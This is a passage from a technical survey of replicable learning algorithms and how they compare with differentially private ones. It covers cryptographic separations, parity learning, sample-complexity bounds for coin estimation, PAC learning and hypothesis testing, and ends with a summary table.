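Bun and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no method can avoid this difficulty for every task. Their example uses *public-key encryption*, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each bit has a huge number of possible encryptions, called *ciphertexts*. The scheme must also allow *re-randomisation*, which means that anyone with the public key can turn any ciphertext into a uniformly random ciphertext of the same bit.

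In the task, all the records are encryptions of one hidden bit under a known public key. The algorithm must return any encryption of that bit. Returning one of the records would be correct but would expose it, so the private algorithm does the following:

1. Discard any record that is not a valid ciphertext.
2. Add k = 1/ε encryptions of 0 and k encryptions of 1.
3. Choose one ciphertext at random from the resulting list.
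4. Re-randomise it and return the result.

The output depends on the data only through the bit that the chosen ciphertext encrypts. Changing one record changes the number of encryptions of each bit by at most one. Since the list always contains at least k encryptions of each bit, the probability of choosing either bit changes by a factor of at most (k+1)/k = 1+ε, which is below e^ε, so the algorithm is purely private. It returns the wrong bit only if it picks one of the k added ciphertexts of that bit, which happens with probability k/(n+2k), or about 1 per cent for ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000.

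Suppose there were also an efficient replicable algorithm B for this task. For a typical seed, B would have one canonical ciphertext for data that encrypt 0 and another for data that encrypt 1. An attacker could compute both by encrypting each bit many times with the public key and running B separately on the encryptions of each bit. To decrypt an unknown ciphertext c, the attacker would re-randomise it n times, run B on these copies with the same seed, and check which canonical ciphertext B returned.

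The proof needs only the canonical ciphertext for 0. The attacker guesses that c encrypts 0 if the two outputs match and 1 if they differ. If c encrypts 0, both runs of B have samples from the same source, so the guess is wrong with probability at most ρ. If c encrypts 1, the outputs can match only if one run returned an encryption of the wrong bit, which has probability at most 2β. With ρ = β = 0.01, the attacker is right at least 98 per cent of the time. Efficient attackers can do only negligibly better than random guessing against a secure scheme, so B cannot exist. The attack fails with the private algorithm because it returns a new random ciphertext each time.

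Correlated sampling would not help either. Two runs of the private algorithm have almost the same output distribution, close to uniform over the encryptions of the hidden bit. To output the same ciphertext, both runs could go through a shared list of random ciphertexts and take the first that encrypts this bit, but recognising that ciphertext would require breaking the encryption.

Bun and colleagues show that the Goldwasser–Micali scheme of 1982 has the properties they need. Its public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a number x that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random u and computes u² modulo N for 0 or x·u² modulo N for 1. Multiplying a ciphertext by a new random square re-randomises it.

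For example, let N = 77 and x = 6. With u = 10, the encryption of 0 is 23 and the encryption of 1 is 61. Multiplying 61 by 2² gives 13 modulo 77, which is another encryption of 1. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can tell that 13 encrypts 1, because 13 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7, and 6 is not a square modulo 7. When the primes are large and secret, no published method can efficiently tell which bit is encrypted on an ordinary computer. The assumption that no efficient algorithm can distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 is called the hardness of *quadratic residuosity*.

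The printed proof has a small gap because its validity check accepts any number that has no common factor with N. When N = 77, for example, it accepts 2, which is a square modulo 7 but not modulo 11. Re-randomising 2 never gives a genuine encryption, so a single record of this kind could appear in the output and violate pure privacy. The algorithm can exclude such records by also computing the Jacobi symbol, which is quick and does not require the factors of N.

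### Why some assumption is necessary

A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but given its value on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input with that value, except with negligible probability. Bun and colleagues prove that if one-way functions do not exist, correlated sampling is efficient, so every efficient private algorithm with finitely many outputs has an efficient replicable counterpart. Any task with an efficient private algorithm but no efficient replicable one would therefore imply that one-way functions exist. One-way functions cannot exist if P = NP, so an unconditional proof that there is such a task would also prove that P ≠ NP.

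Their sampler treats the private algorithm, with its sample fixed, as a function C from random bits to outputs. Suppose C produces 2^100 different outputs, all equally likely. The two runs then proceed as follows:

1. Use the shared seed to draw a random hash function H, which maps every output to a string of 110 bits, and a random 110-bit target u.
2. Look for random bits r with H(C(r)) = u. This is an inversion problem, so it is easy if there are no one-way functions.
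3. Return C(r) if the search succeeds, and otherwise start again with a new H and u.

Since the hash has ten more bits than it needs to label 2^100 outputs, about one target in 1,000 matches an output, so the sampler needs about 1,000 attempts instead of an astronomical number. For the same reason, the chance that a second output matches the same target is only about 1 in 1,000. Two runs with similar distributions use the same target, so they return the same output unless only one of them can produce it.

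If outputs have unequal probabilities, the sampler groups them so that probabilities within a group differ by at most a factor of two, and picks a group at random. It uses a second hash function to estimate how many random strings lead to a given output, and so whether that output belongs to the chosen group. The seed also shifts the boundaries between groups at random, so two runs with slightly different probabilities rarely put an output in different groups.

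### The gap between the two assumptions

The separation assumes that re-randomisable public-key encryption exists, whereas the converse shows only that a separation requires one-way functions. One-way functions are enough for encryption with a shared secret key, but nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from them alone. If one-way functions exist but re-randomisable public-key encryption does not, neither result settles whether privacy and replicability are equally easy to compute.

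Bun and colleagues use public-key encryption to prove their separation, and the output of their task is a ciphertext, not a classifier. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* instead states that the separation needs only one-way functions and concerns a class of classifiers, which would close the gap. Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia still listed the gap as open in May 2026, in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*.

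### Why statistical queries cannot learn parities

The ciphertext task was built to separate replicability from privacy, so it is weak evidence about ordinary learning problems. Learning parities is a more natural test. A parity labels a string of d bits by whether the sum of certain bits is odd, and the learner has to find those bits. Rounding makes every learner that relies on statistical queries replicable with modest overhead, but this approach cannot learn parities efficiently.

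Suppose the examples are uniformly random strings and the labels are +1 and −1. A query can ask for the average of the label times some function q(x) between −1 and 1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the 2^d parities are orthogonal as functions. The squares of the 2^d possible averages, one for each parity, therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have an average larger than τ in absolute value. For every other parity, 0 is an acceptable answer, so answering 0 rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

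A learner therefore needs about 2^d·τ² queries of this kind (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), or about 10^24 when d = 100 bits and τ = 0.001.

*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) cites an earlier theorem about learning with general queries. If a class contains s nearly uncorrelated rules, a learner needs either at least s^(1/3)/2 queries or a tolerance of at most 2/s^(1/3) to do noticeably better than guessing. For parities on d bits, s = 2^d (*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, 2020). With 100 bits, the learner needs either more than 5 billion queries or answers accurate to about one part in 5 billion, and estimating an average that accurately takes more than 10^19 records.

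Parities are easy to learn for an algorithm that can read individual records. Each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2. For example, if the string 101 has label 1, then the parity includes exactly one of the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the parity from d independent equations.

### Why Gaussian elimination is not replicable

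Gaussian elimination learns parities replicably on uniformly random strings of length d. A sample of d+10 strings contains d linearly independent ones with probability above 99.9 per cent. The equations then have only one solution, so every such run returns the true parity. Impagliazzo and colleagues observed this in 2022 and raised the case where the data do not determine a unique solution.

If there are several solutions, two runs can still use the seed to pick the same one, provided they have the same set of solutions. Rare examples can make these sets differ. Suppose most strings lie in a subspace, meaning a set closed under addition modulo 2, and one string outside it has probability 1/n. A sample of size n does not contain the rare string about 37 per cent of the time, so two samples generate different subspaces about 47 per cent of the time.

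Choosing the sample size at random does not solve the problem. Noivirt and colleagues construct one distribution that is bad for every sample size up to 2^(√d−1). Its strings each contain a single 1 and fall into groups whose probabilities halve from one group to the next. For any of these sample sizes, the strings in some group each appear only once or twice on average, so chance determines which of them a sample contains.

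Privacy is much easier to achieve here. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, gave an efficient, purely private parity learner:

1. With probability 1/2, give no answer.
2. Otherwise, select each example with probability ε/4 and solve the resulting equations.
3. Return a random solution, or no answer if the equations contradict each other.

Adding an equation consistent with the others either halves the set of solutions or leaves it unchanged, so it at most doubles the probability of any remaining solution. Because the algorithm rarely selects any particular example, the overall change is within a factor of e^ε. A contradictory equation removes all solutions, but the algorithm already gives no answer at least half the time, so the effect is again small. Repeating the algorithm and privately choosing the best result makes failure rare.

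The argument depends on changing only one record. If two fresh samples each contain three independent strings that the other lacks, their solution sets share at most an eighth of their members, so two runs that pick random solutions agree at most an eighth of the time, even with correlated sampling.

### Progress on special distributions

*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* solved part of the problem in 2024. It shows how to convert replicable learners for uniformly random strings into replicable learners for other distributions. The time and samples this takes depend on the distribution's *decision-tree complexity* ℓ, the largest number of bits one has to check, in a suitable order, to determine a string's probability.

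The method first learns such a decision tree replicably. At each leaf, the checked bits are fixed and the others are uniform, so the uniform learner works there. The final classifier finds the leaf for a new string and applies the parity learned at that leaf. The number of examples and the running time grow exponentially with ℓ, so the method is efficient only when ℓ is bounded. For some distributions with bounded ℓ, this method works even though Gaussian elimination is not replicable. The method also assumes that changing a 0 to a 1 never makes a string less likely. Without this assumption, the learner must be able to request examples in which certain bits have chosen values.

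### An efficient replicable parity learner

Noivirt and colleagues removed these restrictions using a procedure that Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2024) designed for privately solving linear equations in *On Differentially Private Linear Algebra*. The procedure goes through the sample in order and collects each vector that is independent of those already collected. It then removes the collected vectors from the sample and repeats until no vectors remain.

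Each set spans everything left in the sample at that stage, so the spans can only shrink. At most d different spans occur. A rare vector affects only a few sets. Suppose a sample contains 500 copies of 100, 499 copies of 010 and one copy of 001. The first set spans the whole space, the next 498 span the plane of vectors that end in 0, and the last spans a line. If a second sample has 505 copies of 100, 495 of 010 and none of 001, then 495 sets span the same plane and ten span the line.

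The replicable algorithm counts how many sets have each span and uses the seed to draw a threshold t. It keeps the spans that occur at least t times and returns the largest. With t = 60, it returns the plane on both samples above.

Two runs can disagree only if t falls between their counts for some span. Removing one vector changes each count by at most 1, and the combined change over all spans is at most 2. Noivirt and colleagues use these bounds to prove that every span's count differs between two fresh samples of size n by at most order √n, up to a logarithmic factor. At most 2d spans occur in the two samples, so drawing t from a range of order d√n/ρ makes the runs agree with probability at least 1−ρ.

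The threshold also limits how much data the algorithm ignores. Every vector outside the returned span belongs to a set with a larger span. There are fewer than d larger spans, each occurs fewer than t times, and each set has at most d vectors, so the algorithm ignores fewer than d²t vectors. The ignored fraction is of order d³/(ρ√n), so keeping it below α requires n of order d⁶/(ρ²α²).

To learn a parity, the algorithm appends each label to its string and finds a replicable span U of these (d+1)-bit vectors. It then has two cases:

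- If U contains the vector 00…01, the labels are contradictory, because every parity gives the all-zero string the label 0. The algorithm reports failure. This case matters because two runs must agree even on noisy data.
- Otherwise, the algorithm solves the equations from the examples in U and uses the seed to pick a random solution. The set of solutions depends only on U, so two runs with the same U return the same parity.

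The running time is polynomial, of order n²d³, but the sample size in the proof is impractically large. For 20 bits, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, it is more than 10^15 examples.

Noivirt and colleagues also tested a version with a smaller threshold on 20-bit strings and at most 1,000 examples. Over 100 pairs of runs, the replicable learner returned the same parity about 90 per cent of the time at the larger sample sizes, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for Gaussian elimination. This was still below the 95 per cent target, and the scaled-down version has no proven guarantee. The replicable learner was also less accurate, at about 88 per cent with 1,000 examples, while Gaussian elimination was almost always right.

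The span algorithm works over any field, not just bits. Combined with transformations by Kaplan and colleagues, it gives replicable methods for learning subspaces and for producing a small system of equations that most of the original equations agree with. The parity learner is also the first efficient replicable classifier for a class that statistical-query algorithms cannot learn efficiently on any distribution of examples. The learner requires noise-free labels, but finding the best parity for arbitrary labels is NP-hard even without replicability.

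### Online learners

An *online learner* sees examples one at a time and predicts each label before seeing it. Replicable, private and online learners can learn essentially the same classes of rules when running time does not matter. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* shows that this equivalence fails for efficient algorithms if one-way functions exist.

The counterexample is a class that Blum designed in 1994, based on a very long sequence of labelled strings. Any string in the sequence makes it easy to compute all later strings and their labels, but earlier ones are hard to compute. From 1,000 random examples, a learner can store the earliest string and predict the labels of everything after it, on average about 99.9 per cent of the data. The earliest string varies between samples, so the 2024 paper uses a replicable method to choose a position near the start instead.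 This approach doesn't work for an online learner if an adversary presents the sequence backwards, because each new label looks random to any efficient learner, even one that has seen all the labels later in the sequence.

The same paper leaves open whether efficient online learners can always be converted into efficient replicable ones. The known results it lists imply that they can't always be, under strong cryptographic assumptions. In a separate 2024 paper, Bun and colleagues proved that, under such assumptions, some class has an efficient online learner but no efficient private one. An efficient replicable learner for that class would give an efficient private learner through the block vote, a contradiction.

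The 2024 paper converts purely private learners into replicable ones in time polynomial in 1/α, 1/ρ and log(1/β), but exponential in the *representation dimension* of the class. This dimension is roughly the logarithm of the number of rules a random list must contain to include an accurate one for any data source. For parities it is proportional to d, so converting the private learner of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues would take time exponential in d. If re-randomisable public-key encryption exists, no efficient conversion can work for every statistical task, because the private algorithm for the ciphertext task is itself purely private. The paper leaves open whether the exponential time is necessary for classifiers.

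## How much more data does replicability need?

Suppose a survey asks each person d yes-or-no questions, and an analyst wants to estimate the share of yes answers to each question to within τ. This is the same as estimating the biases of d coins from records that each contain one flip of every coin. An ordinary algorithm needs a number of records that grows with log d, a differentially private algorithm needs about √d, and a replicable one needs about d. Bun and colleagues use this problem to show that replicability can require quadratically more data than privacy.

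### Estimating many coins at once

With ln(2d/β)/(2τ²) records, the ordinary averages for d coins are all within τ of their true values with probability at least 1 − β. For τ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this is about 1,060 records for one coin and 2,440 for 1,000 coins.

Requiring stability makes the number of coins matter much more, because small changes in the d averages add up. Changing one record moves each average by at most 1/n, so it moves the list of averages by at most √d/n in Euclidean distance. Replacing the entire sample moves the list by about √(d/(2n)) if the coins are fair. With 1,000 coins and 40,000 records, these distances are 0.0008 and 0.11.

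Suppose an algorithm estimates the biases of d coins to within τ from n records, each containing one flip of every coin. Replacing one record moves the vector of averages by at most √d/n, while drawing a new sample moves it by about √(d/n). Adding Gaussian noise to every average can hide either movement if the noise on each coin is larger than the distance moved, but the noise must also stay below τ to keep the estimates accurate. Privacy therefore requires √d/n to be below τ, which takes about √d/τ records. Replicability requires √(d/n) to be below τ, which takes about d/τ² records for a constant disagreement probability and about d/(τ²ρ²) for a disagreement probability of ρ.

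*Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* gives a replicable algorithm of this kind, which draws the noisy list by correlated sampling. For 1,000 fair coins, τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, it needs about 250 million records. Rounding each average on its own random grid needs about 3.2 billion, because each coin may then cause a disagreement with probability at most 0.0001.

### Why about d samples are necessary

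Bun and colleagues prove that the replicable requirement has to grow in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors. They adapt *fingerprinting*, a method for proving lower bounds on private algorithms, which measures how closely an algorithm's estimates follow the chance variations in its own sample. Write the flips as +1 and −1. Let p_j be the true average of coin j, x_ij its flip in record i, and a_j the algorithm's estimate of p_j. The total correlation is

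Z = Σ_j a_j · Σ_i (x_ij − p_j).

If the algorithm returns the sample averages, coin j contributes 1 − p_j² to Z on average, whatever the sample size. When each p_j is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the average contribution is 2/3 per coin. For other algorithms, the fingerprinting lemma implies that Z is at least d/10 on average if the estimates are accurate to within 0.01 with probability 0.99.

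If we keep the estimates but compute Z with a fresh sample that the algorithm did not use, the terms mostly cancel, and the average size of Z is at most 2√(dn).

For a private algorithm, the correlation of d/10 comes from n records, so at least one record contributes d/(10n) or more on average. An unseen record contributes at most about √d. Privacy requires these two quantities to be close, so n must be at least of order √d. For a replicable algorithm, we can replace all n records at once, so d/10 cannot be much larger than 2√(dn), and n must be at least of order d.

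The last step has a gap when ρ is a constant. Two runs may return different outputs with probability ρ, and Z can then change by order dn. The two averages of Z could therefore differ by about ρdn, far more than d/10 unless ρ is below about 1/n. Amplification cannot make ρ that small, because the sample size n grows as 1/ρ².

Bun and colleagues therefore prove the bound first for perfectly generalizing algorithms, whose output distribution on most samples is close to one that depends only on the data source. This notion allows the probabilities to differ by a constant factor while the share of bad samples and the additive error are only 1/n³. The argument then gives

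d/10 ≤ 2e²√(dn) + 8d/n².

Converting a replicable algorithm into a perfectly generalizing one with these parameters adds only logarithmic factors to the sample size, so the bound also holds for replicable algorithms, up to those factors. Its constant is tiny, since for large n the inequality implies only that n is at least about d/22,000.

### Rounding with less wall

Correlated sampling from the noisy estimates takes time exponential in d, while rounding on a grid is fast but needs more data. Hopkins and colleagues explain this trade-off geometrically. Any rounding rule divides space into cells and returns one answer per cell. Two runs disagree when a wall separates their estimates, so a good rule keeps the surface area of the walls small. The cells must also be small, because rounding can move an estimate by as much as the width of its cell.

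In the plane, hexagons have 18 per cent less wall per unit of area than squares of the same diameter. The difference grows with the dimension. Cubes of diameter 1 in d dimensions have sides of length 1/√d, which gives d^(3/2) units of wall per unit of volume. Any tiling with cells of diameter 1 has at least d units, because a ball has the least surface for its volume. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to get within a constant factor of this lower bound, using cells that resemble the bubbles in a foam. For d = 100, cubes have 1,000 units of wall per unit of volume, and the lower bound is 100.

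Hopkins and colleagues turn any such tiling into a replicable algorithm:

1. Compute the sample averages, as a point in d-dimensional space.
2. Use the seed to rotate and shift the point at random.
3. Round the point to a representative of its cell, and undo the rotation and shift.

The random shift does the same job as the random offset of a one-dimensional grid. The rotation reduces the data needed because two estimates disagree only if a wall separates them, and the rotation makes the direction between them random relative to the walls. Only about 1/√d of the distance between them is then perpendicular to any particular wall.

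Estimating the whole list to within Euclidean distance τ takes about A²/(τ²ρ²) records, where A is the tiling's wall area per unit of volume. This is d³/(τ²ρ²) for cubes and d²/(τ²ρ²) for foam-like cells. If each coin's estimate only has to be within τ, the Euclidean error can be as large as τ√d, which reduces both requirements by a factor of d, up to logarithms.

Conversely, a good replicable algorithm with a fixed seed divides the possible lists of biases into cells, one for each canonical output. The cells must be small because the algorithm is accurate. In a strip about 1/√n wide along each wall between cells, samples from the two sides look alike, so the algorithm often gives different outputs on two samples from the same distribution. These strips can fill at most a fraction of about ρ of the space. If the cells have diameter about τ, the strips fill a fraction of about A/(τ√n), so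 n must be at least of order A²/(τ²ρ²). Since A is at least d, no algorithm can improve on the sample size achieved with the foam-like cells by more than a constant factor.

Every known way of finding which foam-like cell contains a point takes exponential time. The best fast tiling improves only slightly on cubes, reducing the sample size by a factor of order log d/log log d. A faster replicable algorithm that used much less data would also solve this geometric problem, because the reduction from algorithms to tilings is efficient. Hopkins and colleagues build a decision tree once, in time exponential in a polynomial in d, after which each rounding takes polynomial time.

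Flipping coins separately also helps, because the algorithm can stop early on some of them, just as a doctor testing for d diseases can stop running a test whose result is already clear. With early stopping, the number of flips needed to make the decision about each coin (ρ/d)-replicable grows on average as d/ρ instead of d²/ρ². All d coins together then take about d²/(τ²ρ) flips on average, and the algorithm is fast. If two runs may also disagree about up to R of the coins, a worst-case total of about d²/(Rτ²ρ²) flips is enough to decide which coins have a high bias.

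### Learning classifiers

Bun and colleagues use the coins to show that replicable agnostic learning requires on the order of d² examples for every class of VC dimension d, up to logarithmic factors, when α and ρ are constant. In agnostic learning, no rule has to fit the labels perfectly. They take d points that the class can label in every possible way and let a separate coin determine the label of each point. Predicting well then means finding which label each coin favours, and a replicable algorithm needs about d flips of every coin for that. Each labelled example provides one flip of one coin, so the learner needs about d² examples. An ordinary agnostic learner needs only about d examples at constant accuracy, and a private one needs about the same number if the class has 2^d rules.

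Bun and colleagues also give a replicable learner for any finite class H:

1. Measure the error of every rule on the sample.
2. Use the seed to choose an error cut-off slightly above the smallest error and put the rules in a random order.
3. Return the first rule whose measured error is below the cut-off.

Two runs have slightly different lists of rules below the cut-off, but if the lists mostly overlap, the first rule in the shared order is probably the same. Suppose the cut-off can fall in any of T equal strips, which together have a width of order α. The list grows by a factor of at most |H| across all the strips, so in a typical strip it grows by a factor of about |H|^(1/T). With a million rules and 138 strips, this factor is about 1.1, so about 90 per cent of the rules on the longer list are also on the shorter one.

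To keep the overlap at 1−ρ, the strips have to be about αρ/ln|H| wide, and the measured errors have to be accurate to within that width. In the agnostic setting, a measured error is typically off by about 1/√n, so n has to be about ln²|H|/(α²ρ²). In the realizable setting, where some rule fits all the labels, the relevant errors are at most about α and their measurements are typically off by only √(α/n), so n has to be about ln²|H|/(αρ²). This grows linearly in 1/α, as it does for ordinary and private learners, while converting a private learner into a replicable one would give 1/α².

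Ordinary and private learners need about ln|H|/α examples in the realizable setting. Until February 2026, nobody had proved that replicable learners need more. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) then proved a lower bound of about (ln|H|)^(3/2)/α in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*. In their proof, examples are drawn uniformly from d circles of k points each, and each rule labels half of every circle 1.

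Roughly, if the sample is much smaller than dk, moving most of these half-circles by one place changes no label in the sample, so the learner returns the same output. A random step of at most one place on every circle therefore rarely leaves the set of rules that lead to one canonical output. In d dimensions, this is possible only if the set is large enough to contain two rules that differ by about √d places on every circle. One output can be accurate for both rules only if √d/k is at most about α. Choosing k slightly below √d/α contradicts this, so the sample must have at least about dk ≈ d^(3/2)/α examples. Since |H| = k^d, d equals ln|H| up to a logarithmic factor.

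Larsen and colleagues also found a learner for this problem that needs only about (ln|H|)^(3/2)/(αρ) examples. They asked whether the correct exponent on ln|H| is 3/2 or 2 in general, and cautiously conjectured that a sample size growing as 1/ρ, rather than 1/ρ², is enough for every finite class.

Zhang settled both questions in October 2026. If the learner does not know how the examples are distributed, the worst classes with M rules require a sample of order

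(ln M)²/(αρ²) + ln(1/β)/α,

which refutes the conjecture. The hard case has d points and a common extra point that always has label 0. Point i has probability 8αt_i², and its label depends on the sign of t_i, where t is a list of d numbers with Euclidean length at most 1. As t_i passes through zero, the point disappears from the data and returns with the other label. Two values of t are hard to distinguish if they are closer than about 1/√(αn), so the argument about strips next to walls gives a sample of order d²/(αρ²). The same bound, with d−1 in place of d, holds for every class of VC dimension d ≥ 2.

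Zhang's matching learner uses correlated sampling. A rule that makes C errors on the sample gets weight (1 − C/B)^k, where B = nα/2 and k is about 2 ln M. Rules with B or more errors get weight zero, which ensures accuracy. Below B errors, the weight changes gradually with C, so two samples give similar weights. For 1,024 rules, α = ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, Zhang's formula requires about 6.3 million examples, while an ordinary learner needs 116.

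If the learner knows the distribution of the examples, about (ln M)^(3/2)/(αρ) examples are enough. This extends the learner of Larsen and colleagues to every finite class. Zhang's learner first finds a rule g that fits half of the sample. Since it knows the distribution, it can compute exactly how often any other rule h disagrees with g, and it needs the second half of the sample only to correct for the mistakes of g. The probability of such a mistake is only about ln M/n, so the estimated error of h is typically off by only about √(ln M)/n. Setting this equal to αρ/ln M and solving for n gives the bound.

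### Solving many problems together

Estimating k coins is an example of *composition*, where an algorithm solves k problems on one sample. If each problem has a replicable algorithm that needs n records, solving all k takes about nk² records by tightening the replicability requirement on each algorithm, about n²k by converting the algorithms to differentially private ones and back, and about nk by the method of Banihashem and colleagues.

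Going through privacy takes about n²k records. Each algorithm needs an ε of order 1/√k to keep the combined ε constant, which takes about n√k records, and converting the result back into a replicable algorithm squares the sample size.

Banihashem and colleagues also cover problems that need different amounts of data, if the problems are fixed in advance and have finitely many possible outputs. If problem i needs n_i records, a sample of order Σn_i/ρ² is enough for all the problems together, up to logarithmic factors. Their method makes the algorithm for problem i perfectly generalizing with ε_i of about ρ√(n_i/Σn_j), so each algorithm needs about Σn_j/ρ² records. For three problems that need 1,000, 1,000 and 8,000 records, the joint requirement is therefore about 10,000/ρ², up to the same factors. Applied to k coins, the theorem gives about k/(τ²ρ²) records without a geometric argument.

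Knowing all the problems in advance helps because disagreements on different problems can then occur in the same runs. Banihashem and colleagues prove that an algorithm that must give each answer before it sees the next problem needs about nk² fresh records in every round, which is no better than making each algorithm more replicable separately.

In the proof, the algorithm receives a new coin with a random bias in every round. With m flips per round, either the algorithm is often wrong or two runs disagree with probability at least of order 1/(τ√m). Because the biases are independent, the disagreement probabilities add up to about k/(τ√m) over k rounds. Keeping this below a constant requires m of order k²/τ², whereas n is of order 1/τ² for a single coin.

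The two runs have different memories, however. Even if they have given the same answers so far, they have seen different samples, so in the next round they may behave like two different algorithms. The lower bound for one algorithm doesn't apply directly to such a pair. Banihashem and colleagues solve this with a *phantom run*:

1. Start a third run with the memory of run 2, and give it a fresh sample for the current round.
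2. Runs 2 and 3 are now the same algorithm on independent samples, so the lower bound applies and they disagree with some probability q.
3. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them differs from run 1.
4. Runs 2 and 3 are equally likely to differ from run 1, so runs 1 and 2 disagree with probability at least q/2.

If q = 0.01, two real runs disagree at some point in 20 rounds with probability of about 9.5 per cent or more.

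A phantom run also shows that replicable algorithms can ignore irrelevant details of their data. For a coin, the order of the flips gives no information about the bias beyond the number of heads, so we can shuffle the flips before running the algorithm. The two shuffled runs each differ from a phantom third run on an independent sample with probability at most ρ, so they differ from each other with probability at most 2ρ.

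### Testing hypotheses

Replicability can require much less extra data for hypothesis tests, which have only two possible answers. In *uniformity testing*, the algorithm must decide whether N possible items are all equally likely or whether their distribution is at total variation distance at least τ from uniform. An ordinary tester needs a sample of order √N/τ². *Replicable Uniformity Testing* (Liu, 2024) gave the first replicable tester, whose sample size has a leading term of about √N/(τ²ρ). This is larger by a factor of about 1/ρ, while most replicable algorithms need a factor of 1/ρ² more data in the worst case.

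Counting pairs of matching records shows why replicability multiplies the sample by only 1/ρ here. A sample of n records has about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N under the uniform distribution. At distance τ from uniform, the probability is at least (1+4τ²)/N, so the expected number of matches rises by at least about 2n²τ²/N. This rise is the signal. The noise is the random variation in the number of matches, which is only of order n/√N under the uniform distribution. The signal grows as n² and the noise as n, so making the noise ρ times the signal takes 1/ρ times as many records. For a single coin, the signal grows as n and the noise as √n, so it takes 1/ρ² times as many.

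A replicable uniformity tester still has to solve some problems that are as hard as a single coin, which adds a second term. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Distribution Testing*, prove that, up to logarithms, the requirement is

√N/(τ²ρ) + 1/(τ²ρ²).

For a million items and τ = ρ = 0.1, the two terms in the replicable tester's sample bound are 1 million and 10,000, ignoring constants, while an ordinary tester needs about 100,000 samples.

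Liu had proved a matching lower bound only for testers whose result never changes when the items are renamed. Diakonikolas and colleagues removed this restriction by showing that any sufficiently replicable tester must treat most renamings of a distribution almost the same way.

Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers*, reached the same conclusion by putting every replicable tester into a standard form. Let f(S) be the share of seeds on which the tester accepts the sample S. The new tester uses the shared seed to draw a cut-off uniformly between 0 and 1, and accepts if f(S) is above it. It accepts each sample with the same probability as the original, so it is equally accurate. Two runs disagree only if the shared cut-off falls between f(S₁) and f(S₂), and no other tester with the same acceptance probabilities has a lower chance of disagreement.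 Averaging f over all orderings of the sample and all relabelings of the items then ensures that neither affects the tester's decision.

This form gives a simple way to prove lower bounds on sample size. If a tester is ρ-replicable, the values of f on two samples from the same source differ by at most ρ on average. Suppose a chain of distributions runs from uniform to clearly non-uniform, and neighbours in the chain produce samples that are hard to tell apart. Then the typical value of f can change by only about ρ at each step. If the tester is accurate, f must go from near 1 to near 0 along the chain, so the chain must have at least on the order of 1/ρ steps. If a shorter chain exists for some sample size, no ρ-replicable tester can work with that amount of data.

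Aamand and colleagues also reduce the average cost by stopping early. Their uniformity tester needs, on average, a sample of order

√N · log(1/β)/τ² + √N/(τρ) + 1/(τ²ρ).

When ρ is at least τ and at least 1/√N, the first term is the largest, so replicability increases the data needed by at most a constant factor. In the example with a million items, the average sample size is of order 100,000, as it is without replicability.

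*Closeness testing* asks whether two unknown distributions on N items are equal or at least τ apart. Both 2025 papers give replicable testers that need a sample of order

N^(2/3)/(τ^(4/3)ρ^(2/3)) + √N/(τ²ρ) + 1/(τ²ρ²),

and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. Ordinary testers need about N^(2/3)/τ^(4/3) + √N/τ². Diakonikolas and colleagues also test whether two features of a record are independent. Ordinary testers use a random part of the sample to prepare the test, which makes the result vary too much for replicability. The replicable tester averages over all ways of choosing that part, an idea that comes from private testing.

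Diakonikolas and colleagues noticed that replacing 1/ρ with √(log(1/β)) in the replicable upper bounds for uniformity, closeness and independence testing gives the sample sizes that ordinary testers need for a failure probability of β. They leave open whether a general conversion between the two kinds of tester explains the pattern.

Aamand and colleagues also give a replicable test for whether a d-dimensional Gaussian with known spread has mean zero or a mean at least τ away from zero. It runs in polynomial time, whereas the earlier replicable method relied on the slow conversion from a differentially private algorithm.

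When ε is constant, making any of these tests private takes little extra data. An analyst can split the data into a number of blocks proportional to 1/ε, run an ordinary tester on each, add Laplace noise to the number of blocks that accept, and accept if the noisy count is more than half the blocks.

The table gives sample sizes for constant ε and β, omitting constant factors and any logarithmic factors that are not the main term. For problems that arrive one at a time, ρ is also constant.

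| Task | Ordinary | Private | Replicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, to within τ | 1/τ² | 1/τ² | 1/(τ²ρ²) |
| d coins, each to within τ | log d/τ² | log d/τ² + √d/τ | d/(τ²ρ²) |
| d coins, to within Euclidean distance τ | d/τ² | d/τ² | d²/(τ²ρ²) |
| Agnostic learning, 2^d rules with VC dimension d, constant α and ρ | d | d | d² |
| Realizable learning, M rules, worst class | log M/α | log M/α | (log M)²/(αρ²) |
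| The same, with a known distribution of examples | log M/α | log M/α | at most (log M)^(3/2)/(αρ) |
| k problems fixed in advance, n records each | n | at most n√k | at most nk/ρ² |
| k problems one at a time, fresh records for each | n per problem | n per problem | nk² per problem |
| Uniformity of N items | √N/τ² | √N/τ² | √N/(τ²ρ) + 1/(τ²ρ²) |
| Closeness of two distributions on N items | N^(2/3)/τ^(4/3) + √N/τ² | same as ordinary | N^(2/3)/(τ^(4/3)ρ^(2/3)) + √N/(τ²ρ) + 1/(τ²ρ²) |
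| Zero mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian | √d/τ² | √d/τ² | at most √d/(τ²ρ) + √d/(τρ²) + 1/(τ²ρ²) |

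## Which classification problems can be learned replicably?

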